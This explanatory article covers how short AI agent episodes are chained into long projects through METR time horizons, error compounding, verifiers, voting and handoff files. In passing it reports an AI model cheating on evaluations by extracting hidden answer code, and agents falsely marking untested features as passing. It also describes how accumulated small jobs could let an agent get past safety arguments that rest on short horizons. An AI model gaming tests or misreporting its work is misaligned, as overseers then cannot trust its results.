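# Chaining short AI episodes into long projects through memory, scaffolding and many instances

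## What an episode is and how task length is measured

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to write the next command. A single run is limited because the model can take only so much text into account at once and fails more often on longer tasks. Chaining joins many limited runs into one project, either by letting later runs build on what earlier ones left behind or by letting many runs work side by side. Engineers want agents to finish large jobs, so they care whether the limit on a single run also limits the whole project. The question also matters to people who assess the dangers of AI, some of whom find it reassuring that runs are short.

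Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move a payroll program of sixty files from an old database to a new one. The agent opens a file, rewrites it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. All this text accumulates in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time, and after thirty-four files the window is full. The run stops and a new one starts with an empty window. The model itself retains nothing from the first run, because its weights (the numbers fixed by training) have not changed. In the second run, the agent has to find whatever it needs to know about the first on the disk. If a file there lists the finished work and records that the old database stores some dates as text, the agent can go straight to file thirty-five. Without that file, it may spend an hour working out what is done and then repeat the first run's mistake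 with the dates.

Each run in this example, from a fresh context to its end or reset, is an *episode*. The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, starts the episodes and carries information between them. *Persistent state* is whatever outlasts an episode. Here it is the notes and the converted code, and in other projects it can also include accounts or money. A *handoff* passes the project from one episode to the next through persistent state, and a *chain* is all the episodes that serve one project. Episodes in a chain can run at the same time. The company could have started ten *instances* (running copies of the same model) and given each six files.

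An episode can fail for reasons other than a full context window. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted 63 failed runs by two older OpenAI models by cause. GPT-4 most often failed by repeating an action that had already failed (12 of 31 runs), while the later model o1 most often gave up too early (16 of 32). Nearly all the other failures came from bad planning or bad reasoning. Newer models may fail differently, but the size of the context window is still a poor guide to how long a task an agent can manage, so researchers needed another measure.

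### The 50% time horizon

Kwa and colleagues measure task length in human working time. They credit the idea to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who proposed it in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* as an alternative to treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a line that a system has or has not crossed. Ngo's scale uses a time limit, t. If human experts get that long for each task and most of them still do worse than the system across most kinds of cognitive work, the system counts as a "t-AGI". A one-second AGI would have to beat people at answering quick trivia questions, recognising objects in pictures and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Longer values of t add harder tasks.

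Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks, and nobody can test them all. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), the nonprofit where Kwa and colleagues did their study, made the idea measurable by limiting it to a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The first set had 170 tasks. In one very short task, the agent picks out which of four file names is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. In a medium-length one, it writes a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes). In a long one, it makes a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster (eight hours).

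METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks while it timed them. It collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 21 tasks without such attempts, researchers estimated the length. The agent then tries each task about eight times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task gives a graded score, the pass mark is roughly the score a human achieved.

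The next step is to fit a curve. Success falls as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues describe the fall with a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is called the agent's *50% time horizon*. The number β sets how steeply the curve falls around that point.

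With natural logarithms, the formula is equivalent to setting the odds of success at (h/t) to the power β. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one at 50%. For OpenAI's o3, which has a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, the 80% horizon would be roughly 18 to 28 minutes. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and the agent has a 12% chance of success on a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon and an 88% chance on one a tenth as long. Because the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, an agent that gets many tries, with some way to tell a good result from a bad one, can sometimes finish work well beyond its horizon.

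The curve is least trustworthy at its ends. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors points out that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom separately, so a better score on very hard tasks can lower the calculated 80% horizon. Measuring a horizon at 99% success would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, nearly all of them free of faults. This matters for chains because a project with many steps may need each step to be very reliable.

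### What a time horizon does not measure

The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, explicitly rejects the interpretation that an agent with a two-hour horizon can run unattended for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in several rounds. An agent can also run for days and achieve very little.

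A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on two-hour tasks about half the time on average, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If this pattern is general, running the agent again helps with some tasks but not others of the same length.

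Measured task length also depends on who is timed. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times are new to them, like a freelancer on the first day. On a small set of real code changes from METR's own projects, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The agents' results were in line with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A week of work by METR's measure may therefore take someone who knows the project much less than a week.

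Horizons vary with the kind of work. A note for METR puts horizons for mathematics near those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen 40 to 100 times lower. It also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### Current values

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the longest horizon doubled about every 207 days between then and early 2025. The pace has since increased. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in late 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours or so two and a half months later. That result led Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, to abandon a forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 as much too conservative.

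METR's latest revision appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), dated 20 November. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours and a work month is METR's 167, steady doubling at that pace would bring the horizon to a month in another seven or eight months. The forecast in the 2025 paper was between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

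It is unclear how far to trust a figure this large. The full title of the November update also says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and the problem had already appeared with Opus 4.6. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and the model solved most of them. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November suite adds much longer tasks, along with open-ended ones that call for judgment, on which models do worse. But longer tasks are expensive to time, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

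Errors in the human times affect a particular model's horizon more than they affect the trend. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the timings were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

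Cheating also makes task length harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tried with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

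Increasing the horizon by the same factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. On this curve, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time averaged over both ranges hides this difference.

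The strongest challenge to METR's chart comes from data on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons from the chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the chart-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, both of which were in minutes. Naam inferred the chart-based figures from scores on a general capability index, not from METR's tests of these models, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Still, METR's own warnings about clean, self-contained tasks give reason to expect a gap in that direction.

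### Divisible work and the question of chains

METR counts a large amount of work as one long task only if it is a coherent unit that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. METR would therefore call a thousand one-hour mathematics problems "a 1-hour task done 1000 times" rather than a thousand-hour task. Searching ten million words for a few hidden facts is also a short task, because many people could each search a portion. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

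The rule makes sense for a measure of difficulty, but it leaves out the work that is easiest to divide among many episodes. With enough instances, an agent with a one-hour time horizon might get through much of the thousand problems in an afternoon, and its time horizon would still be one hour. The measure also gives no information about the wide range of tasks between unrelated problems and a job that only one continuous mind could do. The payroll program is one of these tasks. Most of its files are separate, but the oddity about the dates affects all of them, and a single line in a notes file deals with it. Debugging might be another, if a good enough log of past attempts can substitute for having made them.

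The measurements already include some chaining. METR limits the text and time for each run, but it chooses the scaffold to suit the model. When a scaffold replaces an overfull context with a summary, the work continues across a reset, and the measured horizon describes a short chain of episodes rather than a single one.

An agent's time horizon, whether an hour or a week, does not show how large a project it could complete over many episodes. Researchers have proposed a separate measure, the decomposed time horizon, which is based on the shortest stints in which a relay of people could complete the project. What an agent can do over many episodes also matters for safety arguments that infer from a short horizon that it cannot carry out a catastrophic project. These arguments must rule out every way around the limit, of which there are at least three.

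Short episodes can add up to a long project in three ways. The first is sequence, in which each episode advances the project a little and leaves notes and files for the next, as in the payroll job. The second is parallel work, in which many instances work on separate pieces at the same time and someone or something combines the results. The third is accumulation, which needs no long plan or clever division of labour. An agent could do small paid jobs, all well within its horizon, and keep the fees in one account. After a thousand jobs, the account might hold enough to rent more computers or to pay people for work the agent cannot do.

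## How errors build up along a chain and how checking limits them

A thousand small paid jobs can survive a few failures, since the fees already earned stay in the account. A chain in which each piece rests on the ones before it is more fragile. Suppose a project takes n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, the steps fail independently, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The project then succeeds with probability

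$$P = p^n$$

If each step in a chain has a 99% chance of success, a chain of a hundred steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a chain of a thousand steps succeeds about once in 23,000 tries. This is the basic reason to think that a limit on episodes also limits projects.

Under the same formula, a small gain in accuracy per step can make a much longer project feasible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps at which success falls to one half, which is ln 0.5 / ln p. That number is 69 at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, a tenfold increase from a gain that would barely show on a test of single steps.

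### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Real tasks do not come in equal steps, so Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, restates the formula in hours. In this model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes counted in human working time, as in METR's measurements. If T is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

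$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

Radioactive decay follows the same curve, with T as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, one 60-minute task is exactly as risky as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon that was a quarter of the 50% horizon, which Ord considers close enough to a third given the noise.

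A constant failure rate describes people less well. In METR's data, people had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, that would fall to 0.4% at 12 hours (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the value for six hours), but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or their success rate may fall more slowly only because the data average people of different ability.

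Ord gave up the constant rate as the likeliest account in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^{\kappa}}$$

With κ = 1 this is Ord's original model. With κ below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next hour the longer it has worked without failing. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The value of κ matters most for tasks whose length is far from the agent's horizon. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, an agent succeeds 0.1% of the time if κ is 1 and 6% of the time if κ is 0.6. METR's own logistic curve, which fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, gives the 12% calculated earlier.

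But the success curve for a set of tasks can flatten even if the failure rate doesn't fall within any of them. If half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours, average success is 75% at one hour and 47% at ten hours. A single constant rate that matched the first figure would predict about 5% at ten hours. The failure rate within each task is constant in this example, but attempts at the hard tasks fail early, so most of the remaining successes are on easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if the slope β of METR's curves is 1 or less, some mixture of constant-rate tasks produces exactly the same curve, so the curves cannot rule this possibility out.

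Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the failure rate changes as a task goes on. If the rate is constant, two attempts at one-hour tasks should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. If the rate falls, the single longer attempt should succeed more often. Zhao made this comparison with more than 60,000 of METR's runs and did not find a falling rate for any model. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, the evidence pointed towards a rising rate. In the newer release, that result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. A rising rate could also mean that difficulty grows faster than the time people take. To settle this, researchers would need runs of the same task at several lengths, which METR's data do not include.

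### What a verifier changes

The constant rate is therefore still a reasonable starting point. At that rate, an agent with a 10-hour horizon has a 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of completing a 100-hour project in a single unchecked run. Cutting the project into ten 10-hour pieces doesn't by itself improve the odds, because each piece has a 50% chance of success and all ten must succeed. If κ were 0.6 within each task, cutting would lower the chance from 6% to 0.1%, because each of the ten fresh starts would go through the risky early phase.

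Now add a verifier, which could be a set of tests, a second model or a person. It inspects each piece before the next one begins, rejects bad work with probability d and never rejects good work. After a rejection, the agent returns to the last accepted state and tries again. An attempt is sound and accepted with probability p, and bad but accepted with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). Rejected attempts leave no trace, so the probability that an accepted piece is sound is

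$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

A 10-hour piece of work has a 50% chance of being sound. If a check catches 90% of faulty pieces, an accepted piece is sound 91% of the time, and all ten pieces of a 100-hour project are sound 39% of the time. If the check catches 99%, all ten are sound 91% of the time. A one-hour piece has a 93% chance of being sound, and if the project is split into a hundred of these, with a check that catches 90% of faulty pieces, all hundred are sound 49% of the time.

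| Chance that the 100-hour project is sound | One 100-hour piece | Ten 10-hour pieces | A hundred 1-hour pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Verifier catches 90% of bad work | 1% | 39% | 49% |
| Verifier catches 99% of bad work | 9% | 91% | 93% |

Smaller pieces help less and less. Mistakes still arise at the agent's usual rate, and a fraction 1 − d of them gets past the verifier. As the pieces shrink, the chance of success approaches

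$$2^{-(1-d)\,t/T}$$

This is Ord's formula with the agent's horizon T lengthened to T/(1 − d), where d is the share of bad pieces the verifier catches. A 10-hour horizon becomes 100 hours when d = 0.9 and 1,000 hours when d = 0.99. If the verifier misses one bad piece in ten, cutting the 100-hour project into even smaller pieces cannot raise its chance of success above 50%.

The extra work is modest. Ten pieces with d = 0.9 take about 18 attempts, or 180 hours of work by the human measure, and a hundred pieces take about 106 attempts. Cutting and checking are highly effective only when used together. Without cutting, even a perfect verifier would have to reject about a thousand complete attempts, some 100,000 hours of work, before one succeeded.

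These results depend on assumptions that often don't hold in real projects. For example, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes software tests that sometimes reject correct work as well as accept incorrect work. If the verifier in the example also rejected a fifth of all good pieces, the 39% would fall to 31%. The effect of piece size also changes if the failure rate falls as a task goes on. With κ = 0.6 and d = 0.9, a hundred one-hour pieces give only 15%, so the ten longer pieces are better.

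The assumption that each retry has an independent chance of success is more doubtful, because GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Zhao cites a count of METR's data in which repeated runs all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. If the agent could never complete a third of 10-hour pieces, a project of ten pieces would have only a 1.7% chance of containing none of those. A perfect verifier could not raise the project's chance of success above that, because it would reject every attempt at an impossible piece. An imperfect verifier would eventually accept a bad attempt.

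Retries also make the verifier's mistakes matter more on pieces that are difficult but possible. If an agent gets a piece right once in a hundred attempts, a verifier that catches 99% of bad work will accept about as many bad versions as good ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that these false acceptances limit accuracy no matter how much computing is used. In their experiments with programming problems, weaker models wrote wrong programs that passed the tests more often than stronger models did. When they counted the harm from accepting a wrong answer, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

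The example also assumes that splitting up the work adds no overhead and that sound pieces will fit together into a sound whole. In practice, each handoff adds overhead, and some kinds of work are much easier to check than others.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that takes cutting a task into steps and checking them to an extreme. The paper uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, models that wrote out the whole solution at once did well with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

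MAKER starts a separate model call for each move. The call receives the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the position that results. MAKER has no outside verifier. It repeats each call until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes, then passes that answer on. If the right answer has probability p and a single wrong answer has the rest, the right one wins with probability

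$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With p = 99% and a lead of three, a step goes wrong about once in a million times, which would leave only a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the computation needed grows as s ln s, only a little faster than the number of steps. If each call handles several moves, the computation grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because longer answers are less likely to be right throughout and less likely to match one another.

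MAKER also discards answers that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), since both are signs of confused reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of steps and chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. They required the winning answer to lead by three votes. In two separate runs on the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step was wrong both times. The full run then solved the puzzle without an error, though one step needed 18 votes for no apparent reason.

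Meyerson and colleagues accept that people had already done the hard part. People defined what counts as a step, and every prompt included a strategy for choosing the next move. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. A short computer program could do the same. The experiment therefore tests only execution, which is carrying out a plan, and not the insight needed to produce one. Meyerson and colleagues add that models usually propose the same strategy when nobody supplies one. In a smaller experiment, agents also split up multiplication problems themselves and voted on the splits. They solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

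Unlike multiplication, most projects have no well-known way to be split into steps. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) describes a harder case, in which people and an agent turned a proof from mathematical physics into a form that a computer can check. The agent could break up an oversized lemma and prove the smaller ones, but people still had to judge where to split it, which route the existing library of proofs could support and when to abandon a route. The paper presents this as an observation about one system at one time, in an area where systems are improving quickly. MAKER therefore leaves open whether AI can find a good way to split a project, but it shows that a very long chain of reliable steps is possible once someone has found one.

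### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula pⁿ assumes that the hundredth step is no riskier than the first. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each common five-letter word. In each turn it sees one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

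Either the growing amount of text or the model's own earlier mistakes could explain the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a record that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were still nearly perfect after a record with no errors, so the length of the text did not explain their decline. Their accuracy fell when the record contained errors, and it fell further when there were more of them. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a series of wrong answers another wrong answer is more likely.

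Models that reason before they answer did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing old turns from the context helped a model without reasoning, and keeping fewer turns helped more. That fix suits this task because the next step needs only the latest total from the history.

A fresh episode works similarly, because its context leaves out the previous run's failed attempts and so contains no pattern of failure to continue. This could help with problems like GPT-4's tendency to repeat failed actions. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three more realistic agent tests and judged that 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, though they warn that such judgments are subjective. But a fresh context does not correct earlier mistakes. If the running total is wrong when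 one episode ends, the next can add every number correctly and still finish with a wrong total.

Reliability also depends on what the scaffold puts into the new context. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured three abilities separately over hundreds of steps: recognising a record that had appeared before, processing the current record and keeping a count. The model made more errors in recognising duplicates as runs got longer, mostly because the earlier record was far back or because it mistook a new record for an old one. It continued to process the current record about as well as before. A block of irrelevant text before each step made the count fail in every run. A list of the codes already seen reduced duplicate errors somewhat, but when the rules were repeated before every step, the model made duplicate errors in every run within 25 steps.

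### Whether an agent that repairs its mistakes has any limit

People complete projects much longer than they could work without making a mistake, because they notice their mistakes and fix them. This suggests that a sufficiently careful agent might have no finite horizon. Suppose an agent makes one mistake every ten hours on average, and finds and repairs each one an average of five hours later. The average number of unrepaired mistakes then settles at one half. If mistakes and repairs occur at random and independently, the chance that there are none at a given moment is e^(−0.5), or 61%. If the agent then spends 20 hours only on repairs, the chance rises to 99%. These figures are the same whether the project has lasted 100 hours or 10,000.

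The reasoning is valid, and MAKER comes close to a real example. If each right answer is more likely than any wrong one and the errors are independent, enough votes will give any desired reliability for a chain of any length. But the argument depends on every mistake eventually being found and still being repairable at that point.

Suppose 2% of the mistakes are never found. These accumulate at a rate of one every 500 hours, and the chance of having avoided them all halves every 347 hours. That is 50 times the agent's horizon without repair, but still finite. The verifier formula gives the same result for d = 0.98, since an agent that checks its own work is acting as a verifier. Telling a model to check its work may not help much. Sinha and colleagues instructed models to recheck their running total at every turn. The Gemma3 models improved at first, then ran out of context sooner because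 of the extra text. The Qwen3 models with reasoning barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck. These are small models from 2025, and stronger agents may check much better, but they can still fail at checking.

An agent cannot undo some mistakes, even if it notices them at once. It may delete the only copy of a database, pay the wrong account or send a confidential file to a customer. If such mistakes happen at a constant rate, the chance of success again falls exponentially with the project's length, however well the verifier judges finished work. Backups and a delay before payments go out can lower the rate by making more actions reversible, but they have to be in place before the mistake.

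Correlated errors are harder to detect because the checks fail in the same places as the work. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested MAKER-style voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a row. With 12 pieces in each block, the solution takes 168 moves, far fewer than MAKER's million. OpenAI's o4-mini had the strategy in its prompt, made one move per call and needed a lead of three votes to settle each move, yet it completed only 16% of its runs. It made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. On such a move, more votes make an error more likely. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a required lead of three and less than 2% with a required lead of ten.

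Isolation makes these errors permanent. A fresh context protects a model from its past mistakes, but it also prevents the model from finding them because it contains only the current position. Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, restores a little of the context. If several answers for a move disagree, the model plays eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the vote is among those longer sequences. A bad move sometimes leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With this method, o4-mini completed 56% of its runs with 12 pieces per block and 76% with 13. Different models failed on very different moves, so a checker built on a different model may catch mistakes that more votes from the same model would only confirm.

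## Passing a project on through notes, files and saved state

LEAD works partly because it lets the model look one position further back. This is easy in a puzzle, where the whole state can fit in a line of text. A software project has thousands of lines of code and a history of failed ideas, so an agent has to choose what to save for the next episode.

### The steps of a handoff

In the payroll example, the context window is almost full after thirty-four files. If the agent has already begun file thirty-five, it should finish the file or undo the changes before stopping, because a half-converted file would confuse the agent in the next episode. It then runs the tests, saves the code and writes a note listing the finished files, the test that still fails, what it has tried on that test, the oddity about the dates and the next thing to do. The scaffold clears the context and starts a new episode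 with the original instructions and the location of the note.

The agent begins the next episode by reading. In walkinglabs' *AGENTS.md*, a template of instructions for coding agents, the agent first confirms which folder it is in, then reads the progress file, picks the most important unfinished item from a feature list and looks at the last five saved changes. It then runs a setup script and tests the program before writing any code. If the test fails, the agent must repair the program before starting anything new. The progress file records only what the agent believed in an earlier episode, so the test is needed to check whether the program works now.

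A handoff can fail if the first agent runs out of context space before it writes the note, or leaves out a fact the second agent needs. It can also fail if the second agent trusts a false note that a quick test would have exposed. Scaffolds therefore usually combine several forms of saved state.

| Form of saved state | What it preserves well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction (a summary replaces the old context) | The thread of recent work | Omitted details are lost unless something else keeps the full text |
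| Progress file | Reasons, dead ends and the next step | It contains only what the agent chose to write, true or false |
| Task list with pass or fail marks | What remains to be done | A wrong "pass" hides unfinished work |
| Version control history | Every saved version of the files | It shows what changed, but often not why |
| Searchable memory store | Far more text than a context can hold | A search may miss the right entry or return an old one |

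### Summarising the old context

In compaction, a model summarises the earlier part of its context when the window is nearly full, then continues from the summary. This needs little planning, but the model has to predict which details later work will require. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted service for long-running agents, warns that these choices are difficult, and that they are irreversible unless the system has stored the original text. A summary of the payroll job after ten files might drop the remark about dates as a minor detail, and the problem could then return in file forty.

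A larger context window postpones the problem, but Anthropic advises engineers to keep contexts small because models find information less precisely as the context grows. A model with a very large window can also still start every session without any information from earlier ones. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 papers, distinguishes the amount of text a model can read at once from a system's ability to retain information between sessions.

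The alternative to compaction is a reset, in which the scaffold clears the context window and gives a fresh agent a handoff file. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the two. Some models begin wrapping up too early near what they take to be their context limit, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction wasn't enough, because the agent was still continuing an old conversation. Resets solved the problem, but they took extra time and tokens and made the work depend entirely on the handoff file. The habit was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so the engineers no longer needed resets.

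### A progress file and a task list

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described how Opus 4.5 failed when it ran in a loop with compaction and only a short instruction, such as one to build a copy of claude.ai. The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once. It often ran out of context partway through a feature, leaving the code half finished and undocumented. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened and spend a long time getting the basic program to work again.

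The other failure came later in a project, when a new instance would see that several features existed and declare the job done. The mistake is understandable for an agent with no memory, because a working program and a one-line request look much like a finished job if nothing on the disk defines what "finished" means.

Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a special prompt. This session, the *initialiser agent*, writes a setup script, a progress log and a list of features, and saves a first snapshot of the files in the version control program git. For the claude.ai copy, the list had more than 200 features. One entry requires the "New Chat" button to create a fresh conversation and gives five steps to check it. Every feature starts marked as failing. Each later session runs a *coding agent*, which makes a limited amount of progress, updates the log and leaves the code clean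 enough for someone else to start a new feature straight away. In *autonomous coding*, a PyPI package that follows the same pattern, a coding session takes 5 to 15 minutes and building all 200 features takes many hours.

The list gives every session the same definition of the finished product and a small piece of it to work on next. But the marks are reliable only if the features were tested properly. A summary of the article by ericfode describes another failure, in which agents marked features as complete without testing them end to end. A false pass mark can do more damage than a missing one, because agents in later sessions have no reason to check that feature again.

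A task list also has no natural place to record reasons. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) describes a project in which Claude Opus 4.6 spent a few days writing software that predicts statistical properties of the Big Bang's afterglow. The agent used its progress file like a lab notebook. Mishra-Sharma recommends recording failed approaches and why they failed, since later sessions will otherwise try them again. A sample entry says that one method of solving the equations was unsuitable because the system was too "stiff", and names the method that replaced it. The finished code would contain only the second method, so an agent that read just the code might try the first.

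Agents can also stop early within a session. Mishra-Sharma describes a common remedy, the "Ralph loop", which sends the agent back to work whenever it claims to have finished. In one example, the loop repeats until the agent states that it has met the accuracy target, up to a limit of 20 times. An assessment quoted in the LessWrong post *ralph wiggum is bad and anthropic should fix it* criticizes the loop because the agent can leave only by claiming completion, and might have to do so falsely. The assessment favors a newer command in which a separate judge looks at the evidence.

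### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

Anthropic's 2026 harness also separates the agent that builds from the agent that judges. A *planner* first turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It avoids detailed technical choices, because a mistake there would affect everything built on it. A *generator* then builds the product one feature at a time. Before each feature, the generator and the *evaluator* exchange files until they agree on what will count as done. Once the feature is built, the evaluator opens the running program in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. If the work scores too low on any criterion, the generator gets detailed feedback and must try again.

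Anthropic asked the harness and a single agent, both using Opus 4.5, for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked right, but the game's characters did not respond to the controls. The harness planned 16 features and built them in ten rounds, one of which had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. Its game was playable, though one level had a wall too high to jump over. The harness cost more than 20 times as much. This was one comparison, judged by the engineer who built the harness, and the single agent did not get the 20 attempts that the same money would have bought. It is good evidence that an outside check catches serious faults, but weak evidence about how much of the improvement came from the design rather than the extra computing.

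The evaluator was unreliable at first. It would find a real fault, dismiss it as minor and approve the work. Even after the engineer spent several rounds reading its logs and changing its instructions, the evaluator still missed bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly. Even so, making a separate evaluator strict was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer stopped dividing the work into rounds and had the evaluator test the program only after the generator had finished a full build. A run that built a music production program took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours of it. The evaluator still found a record button that switched on and off without recording anything.

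The two articles together also help explain why compaction failed in 2025. In 2026, the same model, Opus 4.5, worked through a long build with compaction and no resets, but this time it had a detailed specification and an outside judge. The earlier failure probably came largely from the lack of an agreed goal and a reliable check, rather than from the loss of old text.

### Version history, logs and recovery from crashes

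A version control program such as git saves a snapshot of the files each time the agent commits its work. This provides the "last accepted state" that the previous section's calculations assumed an agent could return to. Mishra-Sharma suggests that the agent commit after every meaningful piece of work and run the tests before each commit. If the agent's computer time runs out, it loses only the work since the last commit. The history is harder to get wrong than a progress file, because git records the actual changes. But it doesn't include experiments that the agent abandoned before committing, and it includes the reason for a change only if the agent wrote one.

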